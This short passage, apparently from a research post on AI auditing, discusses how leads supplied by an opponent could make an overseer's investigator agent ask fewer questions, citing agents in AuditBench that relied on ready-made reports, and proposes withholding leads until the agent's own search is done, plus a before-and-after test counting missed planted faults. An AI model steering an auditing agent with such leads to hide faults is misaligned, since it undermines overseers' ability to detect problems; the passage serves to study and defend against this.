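An opponent's leads might also cause the overseer's investigator to ask fewer questions of its own, as happened in AuditBench when agents received ready-made reports. A simple precaution would be to let the investigator finish its own search before it sees the leads. Researchers could test this by running the same audits with the leads given before and after the search, then counting the planted faults missed in each case.
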